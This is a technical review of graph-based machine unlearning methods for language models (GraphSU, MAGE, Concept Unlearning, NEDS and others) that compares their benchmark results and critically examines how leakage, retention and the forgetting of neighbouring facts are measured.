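The control, Seed-Only, uses the same loss but adds no neighbours. To measure leakage, Khan and colleagues ask about each target using several templates, including paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank sentences, aliases and reversed questions. They count an answer as a leak if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the target's is at least 0.85.

Perplexity on the retain set measures the damage. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, so a perfect model scores 1.

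| Model and benchmark | Deletion | Leakage, Seed-Only | Leakage, GraphSU | Perplexity, Seed-Only | Perplexity, GraphSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, TOFU | Complete | 93.25% | 46.83% | 2.61 | 3.27 |
| | Entity | 96.25% | 54.60% | 4.40 | 4.94 |
| | Partial | 100.00% | 81.67% | 7.90 | 1.91 |
| GPT-2 Medium, PISTOL | Complete | 56.33% | 6.83% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| | Entity | 26.33% | 4.67% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
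| | Partial | 41.39% | 29.17% | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU | Complete | 93.67% | 13.33% | 1.05 | 1.96 |
| | Entity | 25.11% | 15.53% | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| | Partial | 94.33% | 87.01% | 1.56 | 1.07 |

GraphSU leaks less in every row. The largest reduction, 80 points for complete deletion on Llama, came with a rise in perplexity on the retained answers from 1.05 to 1.96. Although both values are small, the rise means that the average probability of a correct token fell from about 95 to 51 per cent. Khan and colleagues accept any perplexity up to 10, which would allow an average probability as low as 10 per cent. They describe this limit as a practical guard against collapse, not a general standard.

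Word overlap with the correct retained answers also shows that GraphSU did less damage than its control, Seed-Only, but the model still lost a large part of what it was meant to keep. On GPT-2 Medium and TOFU, the overlap score (F1) fell from 72.6 before unlearning to 42.4 with GraphSU and 39.1 with Seed-Only after complete deletion.

Partial deletion hardly works. On Llama, seven in eight probes still bring out the target afterward. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which sensitive and harmless facts appear in the same sentence.

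### How far to trust the comparison

Before any unlearning, GPT-2 Medium had a leakage score of 91.25 per cent on the TOFU complete-deletion task. Seed-Only, the control that applies the loss without the graph, finished at 93.25 per cent, so by this measure it produced no forgetting. Seven of the eight comparison methods also scored higher than the untouched model. The exception was GRU, which adjusts the gradients to reduce conflict between forgetting and retention. It scored 38.13 per cent, lower than GraphSU, but its perplexity rose to 79.11. A control that had produced some forgetting would make a more informative comparison with GraphSU.

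The result for gradient ascent is particularly hard to explain, because the model lost much of what it was meant to keep but still leaked nearly everything it was meant to forget. Its perplexity was 24.91, which means the average probability of a correct retained token had fallen to about 4 per cent, yet its leakage was 97.13 per cent. Seed-Only shows the same pattern in partial deletion, with 100 per cent leakage and an overlap score of only 3.2 on retained answers.

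The leakage measure may be at fault. TOFU's answers are full sentences, and "Agnes Tull was born in Venice" has nearly the same embedding as the same sentence with Trieste, so a model that gets the fact wrong in a similar sentence could count as leaking. Khan and colleagues also report a stricter measure, hard leakage, which was only 37.67 per cent before unlearning. The embeddings may also mislead if they come from the edited model itself, because a collapsed model can give very different texts similar embeddings. OpenUnlearning, a shared framework for comparing methods, uses other tests. According to *UnlearningSoup* (2026), the four forgetting metrics that OpenUnlearning found most reliable depend on word overlap, the probability of correct and reworded answers, and how easily the exact text can be extracted, and none of them compares embeddings.

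Poor tuning could also explain the odd result, since gradient ascent is very sensitive to the set-up. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), gradient ascent with a retention term scored 74.98 out of 100 for forgetting when removing 1 per cent of TOFU's authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.00 when removing 5 per cent. Khan and colleagues had 184 targets, close to the size of the larger task. In their main TOFU results, gradient ascent had the same leakage and perplexity with and without a retention term, in both complete deletion and entity deletion, which suggests that the term had no effect. A review, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), reports that gradient ascent and similar methods miss its threshold for forget quality at all three TOFU sizes. This is limited support, because a model that writes gibberish would also miss the threshold by failing to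 match the retrained reference.

The choice of checkpoint is another possible explanation. Gradient ascent can peak early and then collapse, so a rule for choosing checkpoints that suits other methods may pick one where gradient ascent performs poorly. The published figures are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

It is also unclear whether the graph itself produced the improvement. For complete deletion on TOFU, GraphSU added 72 neighbours with weights of at most 0.35, which add at most 25.2, or about 14 per cent, to the total forgetting weight of the 184 seeds. It is surprising that such a small addition halved the leakage when forgetting the seeds at full weight had no effect. A control with 72 random examples at the same weights would show whether the choice of neighbours mattered, but the reported ablations (tests that remove one part of a system) do not include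 one.

For complete deletion, GraphSU lowered leakage by almost as much on TOFU (46.4 points) as on PISTOL (49.5), even though links between records should matter more on PISTOL than among TOFU's nearly isolated authors. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) confirmed that a well-connected PISTOL contract is harder to remove. Seed-Only was also far more successful on PISTOL than on TOFU, perhaps because Qiu and colleagues made PISTOL's answers short and precise, so that an answer contains only the information to forget and has no sentence frame for an embedding to match.

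### Unseen questions, extraction errors and cost

The most useful check uses questions that do not come from the templates. Khan and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which had no access to the graph or the unlearned models, to write 736 new questions about the 184 TOFU targets. They also assembled 342 questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning. A combined detector counted a leak if any of several tests found the target.

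| Questions and detector | Seed-Only | GraphSU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, original detector | 93.25% | 46.83% | 46.42 points |
| 736 new questions, original detector | 96.20% | 93.48% | 2.72 points |
| 736 new questions, combined detector | 75.68% | 62.09% | 13.59 points |
| 342 confirmed questions, combined detector | 79.82% | 65.50% | 14.33 points |

With the same detector, the 46-point advantage almost disappears when the questions change. The combined detector still shows a real difference, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 18 points on the 736 questions. So GraphSU probably makes the targets somewhat harder to recover, but roughly six in ten of the new questions still recover them.

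The facts in the graph are unreliable, but this has little effect on which neighbours are selected. In an audit of 200 examples, the triples from GPT-4.1 matched the reference triples with an F1 score of 9.88 per cent, and those from Qwen2.5-3B with 15.57 per cent. The scores are low partly because there are many correct ways to split a sentence into triples. When Khan and colleagues rebuilt the graph with Qwen's triples, 68 of the 72 selected neighbours stayed the same. When they corrupted 40 per cent of the facts in active use, 69 of the 72 remained.

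Khan and colleagues conclude that the other similarities and the diffusion dampen the errors. It is equally possible that the facts contribute little and that text embeddings account for most of the gains. They did not remove the five similarities one at a time, and they do not attribute the gains to any of them.

The results may also be unstable. With the rebuilt graph, leakage was similar, at 49.83 per cent, but perplexity rose from 3.27 to 9.95 and overlap with retained answers fell from 42.4 to 30.3. Only four of the 72 neighbours were different, which seems too few to cause these changes. All the unlearning runs used a single training seed, which sets the randomness in training, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for using several.

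The graph takes little time and storage to build at this scale. For 4,000 examples, GraphSU built 45,524 edges in about seven and a half minutes, not counting the time GPT-4.1 took, and stored the result in 7.82 megabytes. Selecting neighbours took 26 seconds per request on average and updating the model took about six minutes, while checking for leakage took over an hour. The search for similar texts compares nearly all pairs, so a much larger training set would need an approximate search.

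### MAGE: a graph from repeated questions

A developer who has only the finished model cannot link training examples, so *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from the model's answers instead. The person making the request gives only a name or a short description, so they don't have to hand over the text they want removed. The graph's nodes are names, dates, works and other items that appear in the answers. An edge records an association between these items and has no link to any training example.

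MAGE first asks the model ten times to write short statements about the target and extracts the items in each reply. An item's score is the fraction of replies that mention it. If Trieste came up in six of ten replies about Agnes Tull, Piero Sandrin in three and an obscure prize in one, their scores would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Li and colleagues use a threshold of 0.3 for TOFU, so MAGE would keep Trieste and Sandrin. It would then ask how each of them relates to Tull, and so on for up to three rounds. The weight of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is $v$'s share of the mentions in replies about $u$.

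Random walks through this graph supply the training text. The walk moves from $u$ to $v$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{w(u,v)}{1 + \text{visits}(v)}$$

so it prefers strong associations but turns away from items it has already visited. Trieste starts out twice as likely as Sandrin. After one visit to Trieste, the two are equally likely. For each step of a walk the model writes a factual statement and turns it into a question whose answer is the target's name, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" for Taylor Swift. These pairs form the forget set. Walks that start from the target's neighbours and avoid the target yield a second set of questions, for knowledge to protect.

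Li and colleagues used the RWKU benchmark of famous people to compare MAGE with three other ways to produce a forget set. They used Llama-2-7B and the eight people shared by two of the datasets. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers, so they should be low for the target and high for neighbouring knowledge.

| Source of the forget set | Target, gradient ascent | Neighbours, gradient ascent | Target, NPO | Neighbours, NPO |
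|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| RWKU (Wikipedia and GPT-4) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ELUDe (Wikipedia and GPT-4o) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DirectQA (the model's own questions and answers, no graph) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MAGE | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

MAGE removed more of the target knowledge than the methods that draw on Wikipedia. But in its best result, with NPO, the model lost almost as much knowledge of the neighbours as of the target, and its score on a general trivia test fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Results on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, were less consistent. MAGE removed the most knowledge with either gradient ascent or NPO, but other sources did better when Li and colleagues added either of two retention terms.

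Fictional authors are harder, since the model learned about each one from twenty short questions. On TOFU's smallest task, unlearning with NPO reduced overlap with the answers to be forgotten from 0.95 to 0.25 using MAGE's questions, and to 0.03 using the benchmark's own forget set. Overall utility fell from 0.63 to 0.39 with MAGE and to 0.30 with the forget set. Li and colleagues describe MAGE as comparable to methods that use external data, which is fair for RWKU, but on TOFU the real forget set removes much more.

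MAGE also tolerates false statements surprisingly well. GPT-4 sorted the generated questions into correct and incorrect ones, and Li and colleagues varied the share of correct ones from none to all, but forgetting barely changed. They suggest that a match with the model's own memories matters more than truth. A simpler explanation may be that every question has the target's name as its answer and MAGE applies the loss only to the answer, so training on any of the questions, true or false, makes the same name less likely. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the graph found the right facts.

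### Concept Unlearning: facts that the model lists itself

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, define the goal of unlearning as a change to a graph. They treat a person or event as a node, and facts about it as edges to other nodes. After unlearning, the model should not produce the name when the prompt describes the person, or the facts when the prompt gives the name.

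The method alternates between two losses. For the first, the current model lists triples about the target, and the original model checks them and rewrites each accepted triple as ten sentences. The loss then lowers the probability of the part of each sentence after the name. The current model makes a new list every round, so the loss can also cover facts that come up only after the most obvious ones are gone. In a run on Jesus Christ, the first triples were about Bethlehem and the crucifixion, and later ones were about art and Bible translations. The second loss lowers the probability of longer descriptions that the original model wrote at the start. Either loss can use gradient ascent or NPO.

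Yamashita and colleagues removed knowledge of 30 real people, one person at a time, and tested only facts the model knew beforehand. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy in per cent with gradient ascent.

| Text used for unlearning | Target's name | Target's facts | Other people's names | Other people's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| Triples only | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 |
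| Descriptions only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 |
| Triples and descriptions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 |
| Triples and descriptions, with a list of relations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 89.1 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because Yamashita and colleagues used the test questions to decide when to stop. They tested each run every five epochs and recorded the first point at which both target scores reached zero. A fairer comparison is how much the model's knowledge of other people was damaged by that point, and the combination did far less damage than Wikipedia articles or descriptions alone. Using the triples seems to let the developer stop earlier, before the descriptions do too much harm. On 20 fictional TOFU authors, the combination again made the model forget everything it was meant to and preserved more than gradient ascent on the benchmark's text, though on Mistral the advantage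 for other authors' facts was small (69.4 against 67.9 per cent).

### What the model's own answers leave out

The row for triples alone directly tests whether a model's answers reveal all the knowledge it retains. Yamashita and colleagues continued that run until the model could no longer list any valid triple about the target, so a graph built from its answers would show no edges at the target's node. Yet the model still named the target from a description 80.1 per cent of the time and answered 23.9 per cent of the questions about the target's facts.

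The lists of triples were also incomplete, covering only 38.0 per cent of the known facts about the target in Mistral and 42.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 during unlearning with both losses. When Yamashita and colleagues asked separately about each relation on a fixed list, such as birthplace or occupation, coverage rose to 88.0 and 87.1 per cent. In Llama, accuracy on facts about other people also rose, from 70.3 to 85.7 per cent. But the same list had determined which facts went into the test, so coverage of the models' other knowledge may be much lower.

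Concept Unlearning misses some related facts because its question forces every triple to begin with the target's name. If the target is Agnes Tull, it can find (Agnes Tull, born in, Trieste) but not (Piero Sandrin, translated, Agnes Tull), although its definition of the goal includes both. It also stops one step from the target, so it can't find Sandrin's birthplace.

MAGE can go further from the target, but it follows only items that its extraction step picks out. For one invented TOFU author, Li and colleagues found that the graph recovered a prize, several books, and both a correct and a wrong birth year, but missed his gender and his parents' jobs. DirectQA, which has no graph, did recover the parents' jobs, so the model held that fact and could give it in answer to a suitable question. Li and colleagues also found that covering less of the graph weakened unlearning, but they measured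 coverage against the graph itself, so this measure cannot detect facts the graph lacks.

Asking a model more often would not recover all of its knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each, compared with the ten attempts used in MAGE. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The amount of this hidden knowledge varied considerably between models. Gekhman and colleagues had to supply the missing answers, so an ordinary user might never see them, but someone who already suspected the answer and could inspect the activations might still be able to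 confirm it.

Graphs also differ from model to model. When Li and colleagues asked about Taylor Swift, Llama 3 often gave her full name, Taylor Alison Swift, while Llama 2 and GPT-4o did not, so a developer has to build a new graph for each model. Neither MAGE nor Concept Unlearning traces a fact to the training documents it came from, so a developer cannot use their graphs to remove those documents, and the next model trained on the same data could learn the fact again.

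## Should related examples be forgotten or protected?

An edge in a data graph records that two training examples are related, but methods differ on whether the model should forget or keep examples linked to the forget set. GraphSU treats a close neighbour of the forget set as a possible source of leakage and pushes the model to forget it too. NEDS, described below, and CURE, covered in the next section, train the model to keep the neighbours. For Agnes Tull, the choice is whether to forget or keep example B (she was born in the same city as her translator) and example C (the translator was born in Trieste).

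### Why forget the neighbours?

A model may no longer state that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still retain the facts that Fuji has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that unlearning should also remove the knowledge that supports the target fact.

Let $G$ be the graph of facts that the model still accepts after unlearning, each with a confidence, and let $e$ be the target fact. A function $f(G, e)$ scores how strongly an adversary could infer $e$ from $G$. Unlearning succeeds at level $\gamma$ if

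$$f(G, e) \leq \gamma$$

Testing only the target is the special case in which $G$ contains only the target. Unlike the earlier definition of deep unlearning, this one has no fixed inference rules, because evidence varies in strength. For example, someone who attends board meetings and signs executive decisions is probably a company's chief executive, but may not be.

Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Wei and colleagues approximate $G$ by searching around the target:

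1. They start from the subject of the target fact and take candidate facts from its surroundings in a reference knowledge base such as Wikidata.
2. They ask the unlearned model whether each candidate is true, with the options Yes, No and Unknown, and adjust the three probabilities so that they reflect the model's accuracy better.
3. They keep a candidate if the model chooses Yes and the entropy of the three probabilities, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, is at most 1. They then repeat the search from the items they have just reached, up to a maximum path length.
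4. A strong language model acts as judge and scores how far the collected facts imply the target.

The entropy rule can exclude a fact that the model is more inclined to accept than one it includes. A fact with 51 per cent on Yes and 49 per cent on No has an entropy just under 1 and enters the graph, while a fact with 70 per cent on Yes and 15 per cent on each of the other two answers has an entropy of about 1.18 and stays out.

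Wei and colleagues found that the judge could often still infer targets that seemed to be gone, and that even facts to which the model assigned low confidence helped it do so. They conclude that the usual tests overestimate unlearning. But the judge's training data presumably covered Mount Fuji, so it could rate a target as inferable from the remaining facts because it had learned that target in training. Its scores agreed closely with those of human experts, but the experts may also have known the target already.

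### Why protect them?

Nobody asked for the neighbours' removal, and Piero Sandrin may want the model to get his birthplace right.

The usual standard of success also supports protecting related examples. The retrained reference model still learns from B and C, so a model that had lost all three examples would have forgotten too much. Forgetting neighbours is a stronger goal than standard unlearning, and the reference model could fail the test of Wei and colleagues. When the remaining examples imply the target, no model can fully meet both standards, so a developer has to choose one before comparing methods.

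Supporting facts are often general, which is another reason for caution. To block the inference about Mount Fuji, a developer could remove either the fact that it has a crater at its summit or the fact that volcanic activity forms craters. Removing the second fact would also damage what the model knows about other volcanoes.

But blocking an inference doesn't require forgetting every neighbour. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes the task as tracing the target back to its supporting premises and choosing which of them to sever. In the Tull case, a developer could forget B and protect C, but couldn't use GraphSU's similarity weights to make that choice. That would require a graph whose edges record which facts support which.

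### Which goal fits which request?

People request unlearning for different reasons. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) note in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* that these reasons often lead to slightly different objectives.

Someone who makes a privacy request probably wants the detail to be unrecoverable, which is the stronger goal. That goal justifies removing B as well, but is a much weaker reason to remove C, which is about someone else. The person's wishes also matter. Wu and colleagues point out that some celebrities may not want a model to retain family information from their Wikipedia pages, while others may prefer that it stays.

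Some private details may have no supporting facts to remove. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, describe personal information as knowledge without logical ties to other facts. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, expect even little-known people to have enough recorded relations, such as an employer and a location, for a graph to be useful. Whether supporting facts exist probably depends on the detail. Nobody can deduce a phone number from a person's job, but a colleague's profile may well reveal where someone works.

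A **copyright request** is usually about a work's wording, since copyright generally doesn't protect the facts in it. The request therefore covers the passages themselves, copies of them, and perhaps close paraphrases. A neighbour such as a review that summarises the plot is worth protecting. The standard goal fits well here, but a retrained reference model could still reproduce a passage that other documents quote at length. The developer would then have to add those quotations to the forget set.

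With **hazardous knowledge**, it hardly matters which document the model learned a dangerous procedure from. The removal has failed if a user can rebuild the procedure from steps the model can still provide, so the stronger goal fits best. Pursuing that goal is also likely to remove useful knowledge, because many of the steps are ordinary chemistry or biology that students need. A developer might reasonably accept some remaining risk, a value of $\gamma$ above the minimum, to preserve that knowledge.

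### GONE and NEDS: protecting ten neighbours

GONE is a benchmark for removing facts that a model learned in its original training. Dahal and colleagues took the facts from Wikidata and ConceptNet, a graph of commonsense knowledge. For each fact to be removed, they had a language model write a direct question, paraphrases, an inverse question (from the answer back to the subject) and questions that require a chain of two or three facts. For example, a chain can lead from a film to its director, then to the director's country. The unlearning methods could train only on the direct questions.

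Their method, NEDS, protects the target's neighbours, and they give a mathematical reason for doing so. Suppose that a change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights moves the model's internal representation of the target question from $z_i$ to $z_i + \Delta z_i$. To a first approximation, the representation $z_j$ of another question then moves by at least

$$\|\Delta z_i\| - L\,\|z_j - z_i\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|$$

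where $L$ limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary from one question to another. If $z_j$ is close enough to $z_i$, this bound is positive, so the other question must be affected too. The bound does not show that the model will get that question wrong, but the experiments point the same way. After unlearning, the retained questions that most resembled the forget set had an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for those that resembled it least.

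NEDS first collects candidate facts from the part of the knowledge graph around the target, then keeps the 10 that are most similar in meaning. These serve as anchors. It minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(i) + \lambda \sum_{n \in N(i)} w_{in}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\right]$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of anchors for target $i$ and $w_{in}$ is the weight of each. This is NPO with a retain term, except that the retained examples come from the target's surroundings and not from a random draw. The graph links facts, and NEDS does not use it to choose components.

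Dahal and colleagues report an efficacy score of 1.000 and a locality score of 0.839 for Mistral-7B. Efficacy is one minus the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on the forget set (measured by ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order). A score of 1.000 means the model's answers contained none of the correct wording. Locality is the average overlap on facts the model should keep.

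| Model and method | Efficacy, direct | Efficacy, inverse | Efficacy, chains | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3-8B, before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
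| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

On Mistral, unlearning with NEDS raised locality from 0.653 to 0.839. Gradient ascent, which has no protective term, raised it almost as much, so protecting the neighbours can't be the main reason for the high score. The improvement over NPO, which scored 0.717, is better evidence that the anchors help, though the NPO run used a learning rate five times as high. On Llama, NEDS forgot far more than NPO but kept much less.

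Efficacy also doesn't show how much of the knowledge remains in the model, because a model can assign a fairly high probability to an answer and still never write it. On Llama, NEDS reduced the average probability of the forgotten answers only from 0.943 to 0.786 on direct questions.

The locality questions don't test the neighbours that NEDS protects. Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts about the same subject whose answers lie more than three steps from the target's answer in the graph, and they excluded any fact with a short path back to the target. This keeps the measurement clean but leaves out the contested cases. RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, includes questions about neighbouring knowledge. Accuracy on these fell from 90.7 to 57.7 per cent with NEDS and to 86.7 with NPO, while accuracy on the material to be forgotten fell from 79.6 to 50.9 with NEDS and to 69.7 with NPO.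 The retained data in that experiment came from tests of general ability, so the experiment was probably not a fair test of graph-chosen anchors.

The chain questions also don't show whether someone could infer the target. Most of the chains start with the kind of fact the model is supposed to forget, such as a film's director, and lead to a consequence of it, so they test whether the model can still use the target as a premise. Inferring Tull's birthplace goes in the other direction, from the remaining facts to the forgotten one. A model could score 1.000 on the chains and still retain all the facts needed to work out the target.

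It is also unclear whether anchors chosen from the graph are better than random ones. Dahal and colleagues replaced 80 per cent of the neighbours with random, distant facts, and locality on Llama barely changed, from 0.882 to 0.894. They interpret this as evidence that NEDS tolerates errors in the graph, but it could equally mean that the choice of neighbours matters little. We can't tell which from this test, because hardly any forgetting occurred. Direct efficacy was 0.062 with the correct neighbours, slightly below the 0.074 that Llama scored before unlearning in the main experiment.

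### Does forgetting follow relations that people can read?

GONE and GraphSU assume that the links a person would draw between facts show where unlearning will have effects. PrivUn tested one such link using the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages from employees of a bankrupt American energy company. Chen and colleagues extracted private details such as email addresses and turned each into a question with the same fixed wording. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the details and on news articles, then gave each unlearning method only some of the details (20 per cent in one of the two main set-ups).

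Forgetting spread well beyond the named people. Before unlearning, the model answered 14.53 per cent of the direct questions correctly. After gradient ascent it answered 0.49 per cent of those about the named people and 0.43 per cent of those about everyone else. To see what the spread followed, Chen and colleagues recorded how far the log-probability of each unnamed person's detail had fallen. They then correlated this fall with three measures of closeness to the named group:

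- **Social links.** A random walk with restarts on the network of senders and recipients, much like the one in GraphSU, gave a Pearson correlation of −0.047, which is effectively zero.
- **Similar representations.** The cosine similarity of the model's internal activations gave at most 0.361, in the last hidden layer.
- **Similar gradients.** The inner product with the named group's average gradient gave 0.554 under NPO and 0.731 under gradient ascent.

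Squaring these correlations shows that gradient similarity accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation under NPO and 53 per cent under gradient ascent. Some correlation was expected, since the inner product predicts the immediate side effects of gradient ascent. The experiment also shows that the correlation persists over a full run of many steps and holds for NPO as well.

The result for social links is not very surprising. Exchanging emails doesn't give two people's addresses anything in common, so a link in the network doesn't mean that one person's details imply the other's. Chen and colleagues contrast private details with general knowledge, where forgetting "France" would affect "Paris", but they took this contrast from earlier work and did not test it.

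Some of the private details may also be less isolated than suggested. After further training on 50 examples, even the retrained reference gave 13.14 per cent of them correctly, probably because many email addresses follow a pattern, such as a person's name and the company's domain. A graph linking people with the same address format might have predicted the spread better than one linking people who wrote to each other.

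PrivUn counts the spread as a success because the unnamed people's details are private too. In GONE, the same spread to facts that nobody named would lower the locality score. A developer who sees forgetting spread along gradient edges still has to decide whether the neighbouring examples should be forgotten.

Gradient edges can also reduce how much data a method needs. Chen and colleagues selected the 10 per cent of private details whose gradients had the largest inner products with the average gradient for the whole private set, and applied gradient ascent only to those. An attacker who fine-tuned the resulting model recovered 32.19 per cent of the details, about as many as when ascent was applied to a random half of the set. This helps only a developer who already has all the private examples, because calculating the average requires them.

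### Do well-connected facts leak more?

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a human-readable graph does predict what survives unlearning. Their framework, SKEB, uses one graph of 1,296 characters, places and other items from the Harry Potter books and another of 1,550 items from Wikipedia articles on US senators. An edge joins two items that appear together in the text. The study uses the graphs only for prediction, not in either of its unlearning methods.

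Each prompt gets a score based on the items it names:

$$\sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions item $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the item's distance in the graph from the nearest central character or senator. A prompt that names one central character and one item two steps away scores $1 + 0.85^2$, or about 1.72. The same fact can therefore score high or low depending on how many names the question contains.

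Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on 1,200 prompts per subject. They compared two ways of unlearning a whole subject. WHP trains the model to give generic continuations instead of the real ones, while GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on other text. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores drew out more facts, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, at −0.14 to −0.25.

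Whether a well-connected fact is more likely to leak depends on the unlearning method. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides the answer but leaves the routes to it intact, while gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the weights that connected facts share. They also infer that a public figure's information is harder to remove than a private person's. This follows from the WHP results, but the GA+KL results suggest the opposite.

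To check for a causal effect, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score. Raising it increased factual recall from 0.11 to 0.69 under WHP but reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 under GA+KL. Lowering it reduced recall from 0.74 to 0.12 under WHP and increased it from 0.37 to 0.62 under GA+KL. They say that the rewrites kept the underlying question fixed, but their examples change more than the score. One replaces four named characters in the Room of Requirement with "several students" in a hidden room. They also asked the judging models what percentage of an answer was verifiable fact, not whether it contained a particular forgotten fact. A prompt full of names gives a model more true things to repeat, which could explain the rise under WHP, though not the fall under GA+KL.

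Shah and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict, before any unlearning, what a model would recall afterwards. The best reached an AUC of 0.834 on prompts held out from training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. That classifier also received the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the style of the prompt, so its score doesn't measure the graph alone. Single graph measures scored only about 0.51, perhaps partly because their relationship to recall reverses between the two unlearning methods, and pooling the methods hides it. A simpler classifier trained on one subject and tested on the other scored 0.65 to 0.69.

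PrivUn and SKEB measure different things, so their results don't conflict. PrivUn tests whether forgetting one person's detail spreads to another's, and its network records who wrote to whom. SKEB measures how much a model recalls after a developer tries to remove an entire subject, and its graph records which names occur together in text about that subject. Names that often occur together may also have similar gradients. If so, the explanation that Shah and colleagues propose, shared weights, would fit the gradient effect in PrivUn, but Shah and colleagues did not measure gradients. Comparing both kinds of edge on the same examples would show whether the readable graph adds any information beyond the gradients.

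### When facts share a passage

A developer may decide to forget one fact and protect its neighbour, but then find that the model can't separate them. Wu and colleagues showed that this depends partly on how the training text presented the facts. They fine-tuned models on two sets of facts about invented people, one based on TOFU, with the same facts written in different forms. One form gave each fact its own short text, and another combined several facts about a person in a paragraph. Both forms came in three paraphrases.

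They then tried to remove single facts with gradient ascent and with task vectors, a method that overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights. At many strengths of unlearning, they recorded how much of the target fact and the other facts remained in the model. They summarised the trade-off as a normalised area under the curve, where 0.5 means both disappear at the same rate.

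The area was generally around 0.6 or higher when each fact had its own text. It was close to 0.5 when the facts shared a paragraph, except for gradient ascent with Llama 2 on the TOFU-based set. In most of these shared-paragraph cases, the methods could barely remove one fact without losing the others. Results improved when the request covered every fact in a paragraph or when each fact had its own sentence.

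Targets that had appeared in several wordings were harder to remove, and retained facts that had appeared in several wordings were easier to keep. When both the targets and the retained facts had appeared in several wordings, the overall trade-off between removal and retention improved.

Wu and colleagues suspect that facts in the same paragraph are hard to separate because the model learns them together, but they leave the mechanism to future work. They also tested only fine-tuned models, so the effect could differ for facts from a model's original training. If it holds there, a request to delete one line of a biography will be much harder to carry out than a request to delete the whole page.

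A data graph could record this information as an edge between facts from the same passage. For Agnes Tull, such an edge might matter more than the one to Sandrin. If the developer had trained the model on a single paragraph containing her birthplace, prizes and novels, protecting the prizes and novels might also keep the birthplace in the model.

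## How can a graph show which parts of the model to change?

To find which weights to change, a developer can draw a graph of the model's components and look for the part that produces the unwanted answer. Two unlearning systems, CLUE and CURE, use such graphs to locate both the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep. A third method, designed to make unlearning survive model compression, uses a similar graph only to rank layers. A graph of the training data doesn't show which weights to change, but it can help the developer choose which examples to forget or protect.

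### The model as a graph

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a block that transforms the information at each position in the text. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. A component's input is therefore the sum of earlier components' outputs, and each term in that sum is an edge. A model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, has more than 540,000 such edges.

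Most of them probably matter little for any one answer. A circuit is a small part of the graph that behaves like the whole model on a given task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, write the search for a circuit $C$ inside the full graph $G$ as

$$\min_C\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(p_G(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x)\big)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \geq s$$

Here $D$ measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and the circuit must leave out at least a share $s$ of the edges. With $s = 0.95$, it can keep at most 5 per cent of them. Smaller circuits usually match the full model less closely.

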